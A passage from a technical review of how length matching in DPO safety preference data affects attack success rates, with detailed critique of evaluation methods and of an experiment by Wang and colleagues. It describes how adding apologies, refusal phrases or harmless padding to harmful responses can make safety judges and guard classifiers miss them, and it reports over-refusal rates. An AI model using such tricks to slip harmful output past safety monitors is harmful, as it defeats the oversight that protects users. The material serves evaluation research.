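The DPO model without length control scored higher at first, but after reinforcement learning the length-controlled model performed better. Its training was also steadier. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the suggested reason is that reinforcement learning limited responses to 8,000 tokens, so a more concise model could fit more useful work into that space. This is a reason for developers not to reject length matching because of scores measured straight after DPO, but the result concerns general ability and provides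 little evidence about attacks.

The safety scores, where higher is better, show no consistent pattern across the training stages.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

These scores don't isolate the effect of length control, because each stage also changed the training data and the method, and Ettinger and colleagues give no safety score for an otherwise identical model without the cap. The small rise for the 7B model after DPO also depends on the evaluation. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Instruct DPO* lists 89.2, 90.2 and 87.3 for the same stages, a rise of 1.0 points instead of 0.4.

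Ettinger and colleagues also found that DPO needs a clear difference in quality between the two responses. When strong models wrote nearly all the candidates, the new pairs did no better than the older Olmo 2 preference data. Scores improved after the developers ensured that the rejected response was poor. A tight length cap could work against this by removing pairs in which a capable model gave a full answer and a weak model gave only a fragment. In safety data, a refusal paired with detailed harmful instructions similarly combines a clear contrast with a large difference in length.

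### The ratio filter in LLM-jp-4

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, used a ratio limit for a family of Japanese language models. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the model they were about to train and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Safety responses were scored from 1 to 5, and a pair qualified only if the chosen response scored above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. They then deleted pairs whose final answers differed in length by more than a factor of 1.5.

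The length filter appears to cover the safety pairs, since its description comes after the criteria for both helpfulness and safety data and makes no exception. If so, it would have removed any pair with a one-line refusal and a long harmful answer. The remaining safety pairs would tend to compare responses of a similar type, such as two refusals of different quality, which the minimum score difference of 1 allows.

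The remaining safety pairs made up only 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs used to train the 8-billion-parameter model (0.8%) and 1,327 of the 144,131 used to train the 32-billion-parameter model (0.9%). Liu, Kawahara and colleagues don't report how many safety pairs the length filter removed. The finished models scored about 3.7 out of 5 on a Japanese safety test at medium reasoning effort, but the team did not train a model without the filter, so its effect on that score is unknown.

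The ratio covers only the final answer, but these models write out their reasoning first. The DPO loss, which was not length-normalized, apparently covers that reasoning too. Suppose two final answers have 100 and 150 tokens, and the reasoning before them has 800 and 200 tokens respectively. The pair passes the filter with a ratio of 1.5, but the full responses have 900 and 350 tokens, a ratio of about 2.6. For models that reason before answering, developers need to measure the length of both the text that enters the loss and the text that users read.

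### Controls for a fair comparison

Rerunning the length-only rule on the matched data takes minutes and requires no training. In the made-up dataset, this check would show that the 100-token cap had raised the rule's accuracy from 90% to 100%. The developer should run it separately on harmful and harmless prompts and also fit the small decision tree described earlier, which can find rules that still work when the length gaps are symmetric. If length still predicts the label, an unchanged ASR after matching is weak evidence about whether length mattered.

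The developer should also count refusals before and after matching, separating chosen from rejected responses and plain from explained refusals, because a single total can hide a large change. In the made-up dataset, the ratio limit raises refusals from 90% to 100% of chosen responses but cuts plain refusals from 70% to zero.

Matching by deletion makes the dataset smaller, and size can affect the result in either direction. *LIONs* (2024) compared filters based on response length, response quality, prompt diversity and mixtures of these. Only one filter, a heuristic based on quality scores, did as well as random sampling on both benchmarks, and a dataset ten times larger did better than every filter. In Olmo 3, by contrast, scores on two benchmarks stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. A fair comparison therefore needs a model trained on a random subset of the original data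 with the same number of pairs as the matched data. The subset should also have the same balance of prompt topics as the matched data, because changing that balance can have unexpected effects, as when the Olmo 3 developers added more coding prompts and scores on coding tests fell.

The random subset controls for size but still has the original share of plain refusals. To control for that share as well, the developer can draw a second subset from the original pairs, with the same size and share of plain refusals as the length-matched data but no limit on length.

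Suppose the ASR is 20% after training on the full dataset, 24% on the random subset, 31% on the subset with fewer plain refusals and 30% on the length-matched data. Based on the controls, the smaller dataset adds 4 points and the missing refusals add 7, while length matching itself lowers the ASR by 1 point. Without the controls, length matching would seem to have raised the ASR by 10 points. With 100 test prompts, the 1-point improvement is a single response, so the developer would need to repeat the training with several random subsets before drawing any conclusion from it.

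## Measuring attack success without a length bias

The controls described above isolate the effect of length matching only if the ASR is measured reliably. Length matching can make a model's responses longer or change their wording, and either change can shift the measured ASR even if the model complies with harmful requests as often as before. This distortion can come from the limit on generated tokens, or from the rule or judge that decides which responses are harmful.

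### Token caps

To save computing time, evaluators usually stop a response after a fixed number of tokens. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that varying this number could change the ASR by up to 30% when responses were judged by searching for refusal phrases. Earlier papers used different caps, which made their results hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues set their cap at 512 tokens and replaced the phrase search with a trained classifier.

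The direction of the error depends on the judge. Raising the cap gives a search for refusal phrases more text to match, so the ASR for the same responses can only fall or stay the same. A judge that looks for harmful content will usually find more of it as the cap rises.

Suppose two models each comply with 20% of harmful prompts. The first gives instructions immediately. The second, trained on longer safe responses, writes 120 tokens of warnings before the instructions. If responses are capped at 100 tokens, an accurate judge would find an ASR of 20% for the first model and 0% for the second. Raising the cap to 512 tokens would give 20% for both.

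Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that there is still no standard cap on response length. Some evaluators fix the number of tokens the model generates, and others fix the number the judge reads. Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the full response, up to the marker that ends it, because that is closest to what a user would see.

### Keyword rules

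A keyword rule counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, as *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety* (2024) explains. Mazeika and colleagues tested AdvBench's keyword rule on about 600 human-labeled responses. The rule agreed with the labels 70% of the time, compared with 93% for their own classifier.

The rule makes mistakes in both directions. It correctly classified only 45% of responses that first refuse and then comply, because it counted the opening refusal as a failed attack despite the harmful text that followed. It correctly classified 28% of random harmless paragraphs, since most contain no refusal phrase and so count as successful attacks.

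A safe response without a stock refusal phrase causes the same false alarm, and length matching can produce many such responses. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* describes two sets of safe training responses to harmful prompts, both written by a Llama 3 model instructed to analyze the harm. The first set averaged 36 words, and 94% of the responses opened with a conventional refusal phrase. The researchers then weakened the model's tendency to refuse and generated the second set, which averaged 117 words, with only 0.2% of responses opening with such a phrase. A rule that checks only the opening would count almost all of the second set as successful attacks, even if the responses were safe.

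### How judges react to length and wording

Language-model judges make fewer of these mistakes, but their errors can still depend on style. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful responses, $m$ the share of harmful responses that the judge misses and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{measured ASR} = p\,(1-m) + (1-p)\,f.$$

If the judge's miss rate $m$ and false-positive rate $f$ are the same for two models, the errors shrink the difference between the models' measured ASRs but don't reverse it, as long as $m+f$ is below 1. If the error rates differ, the comparison can mislead. Suppose both models give harmful responses to 20% of prompts and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses. If it misses 10% of the first model's harmful responses and 40% of the second's, which are longer and more apologetic, the measured ASRs are 19.6% and 13.6%, so the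 second model looks safer by 6 percentage points although both are equally harmful.

Apologies can cause errors of this kind. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges. In one test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of it. The alteration either added an apology at the start and left any harmful text in place, or reworded the response at greater length without changing its meaning. The correct verdict was always a tie. The table shows how often six of the judges called the altered copy safer, minus how often they called the original safer.

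| Judge | Apology added | Longer rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | −25% |
| GPT-4o | +83% | −14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67% | −12% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66% | +8% |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 0% |
| Command R | −49% | +8% |

Most judges strongly favored the apology, while extra length had a smaller effect and more often counted against the response. The results for the two Command R models are less certain, because Command R wrote the longer versions.

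In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare responses from two different models after altering every response from one of them. Apologies changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, while longer wording changed it by at most 2. An ASR judge usually scores one response at a time instead of choosing between two, so the size of the effect may be different.

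Length can matter more when the added text is harmless. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that surrounding a harmful answer with unrelated harmless text led some judges to miss far more harmful responses. One judge missed more of them as the added text grew longer. The two findings are compatible because a longer rewording keeps the harm spread throughout the response, while harmless additions make it a smaller part of what the judge reads. If a length-matched model surrounds harmful instructions with long explanations, a judge could miss its harmful responses in the same way.

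Eiras and colleagues also had a language model rewrite responses in other styles. A human annotator's labels hardly changed, but the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of 50 harmful responses written as stories, up from 6 of 50 in the original style. Its accuracy improved slightly on responses rewritten as bullet points.

Refusal phrases can mislead guard models too, the classifiers that screen prompts and responses for harm and that evaluators often use as judges. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that adding a refusal phrase to a harmful response could change a guard's verdict to harmless. Adding neutral sentences mostly had little effect, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the change.

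The likely cause is a confound like the one in safety preference data. In WildGuardMix, a dataset for training guards, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful", so a guard can learn to treat a refusal phrase as a sign of safety. The effect varied widely between guards and was weak in two whose training data included more varied safe responses, such as explanations and offers of other help.

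The instructions for some judges favor longer answers. Mazeika and colleagues' criteria for HarmBench exclude vague or very short instances of harmful behavior. The StrongREJECT rubric, a common set of scoring instructions for judges, gives more points to specific and convincing answers, and a short answer has less room for specifics. Both choices are reasonable, but if training makes a model's harmful answers shorter, the measured harm could fall even if the model complies just as often.

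### Length and padding in refusals

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* checks in two ways whether the judge favors long refusals. The first check is the comparison of 998 refusals mentioned earlier. Three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different kind of safe response, produced these refusals in response to AdvBench prompts. The judge scored their harm from 1 (safest) to 5.

| Safe responses used in training | Refusals | Mean length | Mean harm score |
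|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal sentences | 315 | 17 words | 1.09 |
| Ordinary responses from a chat model | 331 | 26 words | 1.05 |
| Explanations written for each prompt | 352 | 71 words | 1.09 |

Across all 998 refusals, length and judged harm had a correlation of 0.208, so longer refusals tended to score as slightly more harmful. Length accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. Since 96.3% of the refusals received a 1, the correlation depends on only about 37 responses with higher scores.

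This is evidence that the judge does not reward long refusals. The researchers caution that it is only an association, because they did not vary length independently in these responses. For example, the longer refusals might have discussed the harmful topic in more detail, which could have offset a bias toward length.

The second check did vary length. The researchers paired each AdvBench prompt with either a terse refusal or one padded with empty text, and both versions received the safest possible score. Padding brought no advantage, but the terse refusal's score could not have improved. Padding a harmful answer would be a stronger test, because the judge could mistakenly rate the padded version safer than the unpadded one.

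The token cap may also have affected the first check. The refusals appear to come from responses limited to 100 new tokens, and the longest had 95 words. The explanations used in training averaged 117 words, so the cap probably cut off many of the longer refusals. The judge would have missed any harmful text after the cutoff.

### A procedure for comparing models

The developer should generate every model's responses with the same token cap, system prompt, message format and sampling settings. These details can matter as much as the training data. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups and found ASRs from 71% to 85%, and an ASR of 47% without a system prompt.

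The cap on response length should be high enough that nearly all responses end on their own, and the developer should report the share that reach it. The developer can then cut the stored responses to 100, 200 and 512 tokens and judge each version without generating new ones. If the difference in attack success rate between two models changes with the cutoff, no single rate describes it properly. Judging software may also shorten long responses, so the developer needs to check its length limit too.

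Using two different kinds of judge, such as a trained safety classifier and a general language model with a detailed rubric, is better than using one. Beyer and colleagues compared the HarmBench classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on more than 5 million responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% on some attacks. The difference also varied between models, reaching 24%, even though all four models in that comparison were derived from Mistral 7B.

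Two judges can differ on which model is safer. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the guard model Llama Guard 3 marked 92.5% of a base model's responses as unsafe before training on fixed refusals and 44.6% after. The StrongREJECT rubric gave the base model a slightly lower harm score than the trained model (0.261 compared with 0.290), possibly because many of the base model's answers were unsafe but too vague to be useful.

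A keyword rule can serve as a third measure. If its ASR rises while the two judges' scores stay the same, the wording of the refusals has probably changed. Wang and colleagues report both keyword and judge scores in their length-matching experiment.

Combining judges into a panel also helps. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got the best results from three judges chosen partly because some of their biases were opposed, but apologies still affected that panel's verdicts. They found that GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when it rejudged the same pairs at the setting meant to remove randomness. Repeating the judging and averaging the results reduces this noise.

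Before relying on a judge, the developer can test it on the four kinds of response described earlier for reward models: short and long refusals, and short and long harmful answers. Adding an apology to some of the harmful answers would check for the strongest bias that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found.

People should then label a random sample of responses from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for a new attack or defense. The sample should include responses that the judge flagged and ones that it didn't. After adjusting for how many of each the sample contains, the developer can estimate $m$ and $f$ for each model and solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

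$$p = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - f}{1 - m - f}.$$

In the earlier example, this correction brings both models' rates, 19.6% and 13.6%, back to 20%. With only 100 labels, the estimates of $m$ and $f$ will be rough, so the correction is most useful for detecting large differences in judge error.

Human labels are especially important for attacks that alter the prompt. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from four models under five kinds of attack, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their accuracy in ordinary use is probably higher, because the first judge had already misclassified every harmless response in this subset.

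The study corrects the attack success rate (ASR) by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. An ASR of 30% with a precision of 60% becomes 18%. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses the judge missed, so the sample should also include responses that the judge did not flag.

The developer should report plain and adversarial prompts separately, because a model can refuse plain requests reliably and still fail when an attacker supplies the start of a compliant answer. Every model should also get the same number of attempts per prompt, because false alarms become more likely with more attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 attempts is 64%.

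Each ASR should appear beside the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of response length, with separate figures for refusals and harmful answers. A large change in length is a reason to label more responses by hand. Comparing only responses of equal length would be a mistake, because training may have changed response length and the comparison would discard that part of training's effect.

The ASR also needs a margin of error. With about 150 prompts, this margin is as wide as the one given earlier for the length-only rule. When two models answer the same prompts, counting the prompts where the verdicts on their responses differ usually gives a more precise comparison than treating the two ASRs as independent.

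Finally, the developer should measure over-refusal with a set such as XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A judge should classify these responses too, since a keyword rule would miss a polite explanation that never answers the question. With 250 safe prompts, an over-refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points. Beyer and colleagues suggest extending XSTest or using the larger set of harmless prompts in CoCoNot. These tests take little compute because each prompt needs only one response.

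## The experiment that matched lengths and measured attack success

The most direct test of length matching on safety data is a small follow-up experiment by Wang and colleagues. After training on preference pairs, their model complied with about half of a set of harmful requests, and they wanted to know whether a difference in response length was the cause. The attack success rate was 51% before they matched the average lengths and 49% after. A change that small could easily be chance, and the test used too few prompts to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

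### Models, training data and test prompts

Wang and colleagues started with six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first applied ordinary fine-tuning to each model, using 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then ran DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, with three passes through the data and a $\beta$ of 0.1. They limited training sequences to 1,024 tokens.

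The experiment used seven versions of the preference data, all built from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, so only the responses differed. The table describes each version and gives the results for Llama 2 7B. The harm score runs from 1 to 5.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | ASR, GPT-4o judge | ASR, keyword rule | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred response from PKU-SafeRLHF | Model's own | 51% | 74% | 3.19 |
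| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53% | 64% | 3.54 |
| A larger model's | Model's own | 47% | 69% | 3.23 |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 39% | 60% | 2.79 |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 25% | 42% | 2.53 |
| Human-preferred response from PKU-SafeRLHF | The other PKU-SafeRLHF response | 22% | 64% | 2.38 |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 10% | 66% | 1.88 |

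The length experiment used the data in the first row, called "mixed pairs" below. The last two rows are the human-labelled pairs and the self-generated pairs. Wang and colleagues call the chosen responses in the mixed pairs "human-chosen", but people only picked them, rather than writing them, from the Llama-family responses that Ji and colleagues had collected. A mixed pair therefore usually compares the output of two different models.

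For the safety test, each trained model answered the first 100 prompts in AdvBench. GPT-4o then rated each response from 1 to 5 using Meta's usage policy and a scoring guide. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

The prompts that the paper describes as jailbreaking appear to be plain harmful requests. The test description mentions no adversarial suffix or jailbreak template, and the one printed example is "Write a script that can exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system". The ASR therefore seems to measure how often a model complies with direct harmful requests. Length matching could have a different effect on attacks that disguise the request or supply the start of an answer.

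### What the judge and the keyword rule measured

A response could score 5 without being usable. For the example prompt, the model trained on mixed pairs wrote 93 words about what such a script should be able to do. The response mentioned buffer overflows and SQL injection but included no code, and GPT-4o still gave it a 5. The ASR therefore measures compliance more than practical danger.

Counting only scores of 5 as successes makes little difference to the ASR for the mixed pairs. If 51 of 100 responses scored 5 and the mean was 3.19, the other 49 scored 64 points in total, 15 more than if each had scored 1. At most five of them could have scored 4, so counting 4s as successes would raise the ASR to at most 56%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 26% for the self-generated pairs, so the large difference between the two datasets would remain.

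Under the keyword rule, the ASR for the mixed pairs is only 8 percentage points higher than for the self-generated pairs (74% and 66%), compared with 41 points higher under GPT-4o. For one of the Mistral models, the human-labelled pairs led to an ASR of 90% by keyword and 4% by GPT-4o. The two measures probably differ because many safe responses contain no phrase from the keyword list. In the printed example, the model trained on self-generated pairs refused by calling the instruction "not appropriate for this platform" and pointing to the terms of service.

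Wang and colleagues give keyword scores for the seven datasets but not for the length-matched one, so readers cannot tell whether matching changed how the model words its refusals. Their safety results also include no test of over-refusal, so some of the advantage of self-generated pairs could come from a greater tendency to refuse prompts in general.

### Why they suspected length

Earlier work, including that of Park and colleagues, had shown that models trained with DPO exploit length, typically by writing longer answers. Wang and colleagues plotted the response lengths in their mixed pairs. In the safety data, which used PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the models' own responses were the rejected ones, and they were much longer on average than the chosen responses. In the general data, which used UltraFeedback prompts, the models' own responses were shorter. The mixed pairs harmed safety but not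 general ability, so the reversed length gap was a plausible cause.

This is fairly weak evidence against length as the explanation, because the two datasets differ in far more than the direction of the length gap. The five benchmarks used to measure general ability (ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande) also usually ask a model to choose among fixed answers, so a model could start writing much shorter or longer responses without its scores changing. Llama 2 7B averaged 53% on these benchmarks after training on human-labelled pairs and 52% after training on mixed pairs.

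A model that learned a length rule from the mixed safety pairs would prefer short responses. This doesn't fit well with the responses to one test prompt, which the model trained on mixed pairs answered in 93 words and the model trained on self-generated pairs refused in 36. One prompt is weak evidence, however, and the published results don't give the lengths of the other test responses.

A comparison within the safety data gives a better reason to examine the rejected responses. The mixed pairs and the human-labelled pairs have the same prompts and the same source of chosen responses, but the rejected responses come from the model in training in the mixed pairs and from PKU-SafeRLHF in the human-labelled pairs.

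| Model | ASR, mixed pairs | ASR, human-labelled pairs | ASR, self-generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 22% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 27% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 31% | 4% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68% | 41% | 29% |

Replacing the rejected response with the model's own made safety training much less effective, raising the ASR by 27 to 37 points in all six models. Length may explain this, but so may the labeling, because the mixed pairs apparently mark the model's own response as rejected without anyone checking that it is worse. If that response was a refusal, or if the human-preferred response was harmful, training on the pair would make the model less safe whatever the lengths.

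### The result

Wang and colleagues tested three possible explanations, each by changing one feature of the mixed pairs and training again.

The researchers made the mean lengths of the chosen and rejected responses similar. They also removed formatting artifacts from the models' own responses, such as speaker names, list symbols and markers for an empty input or output. GPT-4 rated how closely each response addressed its prompt, on a scale of 1 to 5. A sample of 200 showed noticeable differences between the two sources, so the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses had the same rating.

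| Training data | ASR | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | 51% | | |
| Mean lengths matched | 49% | −2 | −16 to +12 |
| Format artifacts removed | 60% | +9 | −5 to +23 |
| Relevance ratings equal | 53% | +2 | −12 to +16 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the three changes significantly reduced the attack success rate (ASR). They don't name the model, but the starting ASR of 51% matches only Llama 2 7B's. The six models average 56.5% on mixed pairs, so the 51% isn't their average. The length result therefore appears to come from one model.

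### How much 100 prompts can show

The paper gives no margins of error for these changes, but the number of prompts is enough to estimate them. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two attack success rates and $n$ is the number of prompts for each model, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.51\times0.49}{100}+\frac{0.49\times0.51}{100}} \approx 0.071.$$

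Assuming the two sets of verdicts are independent, the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from −16 to +12 percentage points. The data are therefore consistent with length matching having lowered the ASR by 16 points, which would be a useful improvement, or having raised it by 12.

The number of prompts needed to detect a true change of size $d$ with 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of a statistically significant result, is

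$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{d^2}.$$

An experiment would need about 9,800 prompts for each model to be likely to detect a change of 2 points. With 100 prompts, it would be likely to detect only a change of about 20 points or more. "No significant improvement" accurately describes the result, but it is not evidence that matching had no effect.

The experiment is more informative about large effects. The mixed pairs gave an ASR 41 points higher than the self-generated pairs, and matching the mean lengths lowered the ASR by 2 points. The interval for that reduction extends to 16 points, about 40% of the difference. The length-matched model's ASR was still 39 points above that of the model trained on self-generated pairs, with an interval of 28 to 50. A difference in mean length therefore can't be the main reason the mixed pairs did so badly on this model, unless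 the matching introduced some other harm that hid its benefit.

### Paired verdicts and repeated training

The two models answered the same 100 prompts, so a paired analysis could give a narrower interval. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which the attack succeeded only before matching and $c$ the number on which it succeeded only after. The change in ASR depends on $b-c$, which is 2 here, and its standard error is

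$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the verdicts differed on 10 prompts, six in one direction and four in the other, the interval would be −8 to +4 points. If they differed on 50 prompts, split 26 to 24, it would be −16 to +12, the same as before. Wang and colleagues publish only the totals, so the number of prompts with differing verdicts is unknown. A paired design would also reduce the number of prompts a larger study needs. If the verdicts differed on 10% of prompts, detecting a 2-point change would take about 2,000 prompts instead of 9,800.

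Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs. Training the same model on the same pairs in a different random order can change which prompts it refuses, and the paper reports only one ASR for each version of the data. If this variation had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the interval for independent verdicts would widen to about −18 to +14, and detecting a 2-point change would still take about 35 training runs for each version of the data, even with unlimited prompts.

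The judge also adds some noise. If GPT-4o were as inconsistent here as GPT-4 Turbo was in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's pairwise test, judging the same responses again would change about six of the 100 verdicts, while length matching produced a net change of two.

### What the matching may have left in place

Wang and colleagues matched only the mean lengths. The earlier four-pair example showed that even when the means are equal, a rule based on length can still identify the chosen response in every pair. Their plot of the matched data shows two distributions with similar averages. They don't report how often the shorter response was still the chosen one, so length may have been almost as useful a cue for the model after matching as before.

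They also don't describe how they matched the lengths or how many pairs remained. If they deleted pairs, the comparison needs a control with the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and the paper reports none. If they shortened or regenerated responses, the content or the source changed too. The relevance test has a similar problem, since keeping only pairs with equal ratings must have removed some data.

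Length matching could also have had two effects that partly cancelled out. If the experiment used the ordinary DPO loss, matching the mean lengths would have weakened the length cue and made the two responses' contributions to the margin more equal. If one change helped safety and the other harmed it, the ASR could stay the same even though length affected safety in both ways.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that the model relies on. Suppose a model can identify the rejected response from any one of three cues: its length, its stray formatting or its poor relevance. Removing one cue would leave the other two, so the ASR wouldn't change in any of the three tests. Removing all three differences at once would test this possibility, but the published results don't include such a test.

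The format test produced the largest change, a 9-point rise in ASR, although the interval includes zero. The test removed symbols and markers from the rejected responses, which would also have narrowed the length gap slightly by making those responses shorter.

### Linear separability as an alternative explanation

Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learns to recognize the source of a response from a combination of subtle features. To investigate, they trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a response, to give chosen responses a score of 1 and rejected ones a score of 0. If the classifier makes few errors, the two groups are linearly separable.

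In the pairs that had GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, those responses scored close to 1 and the model's own close to 0, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more in the self-generated pairs. During training, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high on the self-generated pairs.

Their explanation is that the model quickly learns to tell GPT-4o's writing from its own by style. Once it can rank the pairs by a wide margin this way, training puts little pressure on it to learn anything about harm.

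They then plotted each trained model's ASR against the classifier's loss on its training data. A low loss means that the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. ASR was lowest when the responses were moderately easy to tell apart. The models appeared to learn superficial patterns when the responses were very easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the responses were very hard to tell apart, the pairs differed too little in safety or had contradictory labels.

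The plot is suggestive but doesn't establish that separability causes a high ASR. It covers six models and six or seven datasets, and the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses and how the pairs were selected. For example, the self-generated pairs are harder to separate, and a reward model chose the better response. Neither is true of the direct pairings with GPT-4o's responses, so either could explain the difference in ASR.

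High separability isn't necessarily a fault in safety data. A dataset that pairs clear refusals with detailed harmful instructions should be easy to separate because the responses differ in safety. But the classifier's loss could be just as low if the responses differed only in style, so the loss alone doesn't show which kind of difference the classifier found. High separability is a problem if the separating feature stops predicting safety on new prompts or in the model's own responses.

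The length result is compatible with this explanation. Matching the mean lengths removes at most one feature a classifier could use, so the two sources might have remained easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues could check this by running the classifier on the length-matched pairs, but they report no such result. Their explanation predicts an ASR of 49% if separability barely changed, but it would count against the explanation if the pairs became much harder to separate and the ASR still didn't fall.

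Research on general instruction following has found that training on pairs with a clear difference in quality helps. *Less is More* (2025) describes a way to select pairs with a large margin between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. Training Llama and Mistral models on 10% of UltraFeedback selected this way raised their AlpacaEval 2 scores by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with training on all of it. This doesn't contradict the safety result, because two responses can differ greatly in reward even when they come from the same model and have a similar style.

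Developers also disagree about how much the two responses should differ in reward when both come from the model being trained. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues question the usual practice of pairing the highest-reward response with the lowest-reward one. The self-generated pairs in the safety experiment followed that practice and still gave the lowest ASR for all six models.

### Replications and later versions

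Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison of response sources on a second dataset, using 10,000 harmful prompts from the harmless half of hh-rlhf. Self-generated pairs again produced safer models than the alternatives, so that finding doesn't depend on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The researchers didn't test length matching on the second dataset.

The paper first appeared in April 2025 and was later published at the second Conference on Language Modeling. A search found no independent replication of the length experiment, no published reply to it, and no later version with more prompts or models.

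A more precise replication could use existing prompts and models. AdvBench has about 500 harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues had already prepared six models. Testing all six models on every request would give about 3,000 verdicts for each version of the data and, if the verdicts were independent, reduce the margin of error from 14 percentage points to about 2.5. The real margin would be somewhat wider because several models may fail on the same prompts and each training run adds its own variation. Training six models would at least show whether matching lengths changes attack success in the same direction in most of them.

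## Other experiments on the length, wording and source of safety responses

Several experiments from 2026 test the length hypothesis indirectly by changing features of safety responses that usually vary with length, such as a stock refusal sentence, an explanation of the refusal or the model that wrote the response. If a model's behavior changes with one of these features while length stays about the same, something other than length must be responsible.

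### Refusal sentences and explanations of similar length

Kim and Kim edited the responses to 256 harmful prompts into several versions. One kept only the stock refusal sentence, another only the explanation, a third the refusal followed by the explanation, and a fourth only the first sentence of the explanation. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

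The table averages their published rates across the four models. OKTest, like XSTest, measures over-refusal, and MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful prompts.

| Training response | Mean length, characters | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OKTest | Compliance, AdvBench | Compliance, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 89 | 54% | 49% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| One-sentence explanation | 98 | 30% | 30% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
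| Full explanation | 361 | 30% | 30% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Refusal sentence and full explanation | 457 | 58% | 50% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The full explanation is four times as long as the refusal sentence, so comparing those two versions can't separate the effect of length from that of content. The one-sentence explanation is only 9 characters longer than the refusal sentence on average, and over-refusal on XSTest was 30% with it and 54% with the refusal sentence. The difference ranged from 14 to 38 percentage points across the four models. Cutting the explanation from 361 characters to 98 didn't change over-refusal, but adding a refusal sentence to the full explanation raised it to 58%. Over-refusal therefore depended on the refusal sentence, and length made little difference.

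Moving the refusal sentence from the beginning of the response to the end also reduced average over-refusal on XSTest, from 58% to 41%, even though this barely changes the length. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every full explanation, over-refusal rose from 30% to 49%, although the phrase expresses no refusal and adds only about 20 characters. They suggest that the model links a repeated opening to alarming words in the prompt.

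When the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of safe XSTest prompts refused by the Llama model trained only on stock refusal sentences rose from 52% to 84%. The rate for the model trained on full explanations stayed at about 30%.

These over-refusal rates come from a strict judge, which counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the answer went on to help. Training on refusal sentences probably produces more disclaimers, so the rates may overstate how often users would go without an answer. For the Llama model trained on full explanations, the over-refusal rate on XSTest was 29% with the strict judge and 19% with a looser one. Kim and Kim don't report the looser judge's figures for the other versions.

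The experiment is less informative about attack success. Every version had an average compliance rate below 5% on plain harmful prompts, so length could make little difference. The 4.5% for full explanations on MaliciousInstruct may also be too high, since the same version averaged only 1% when GPT-5.1 judged compliance.

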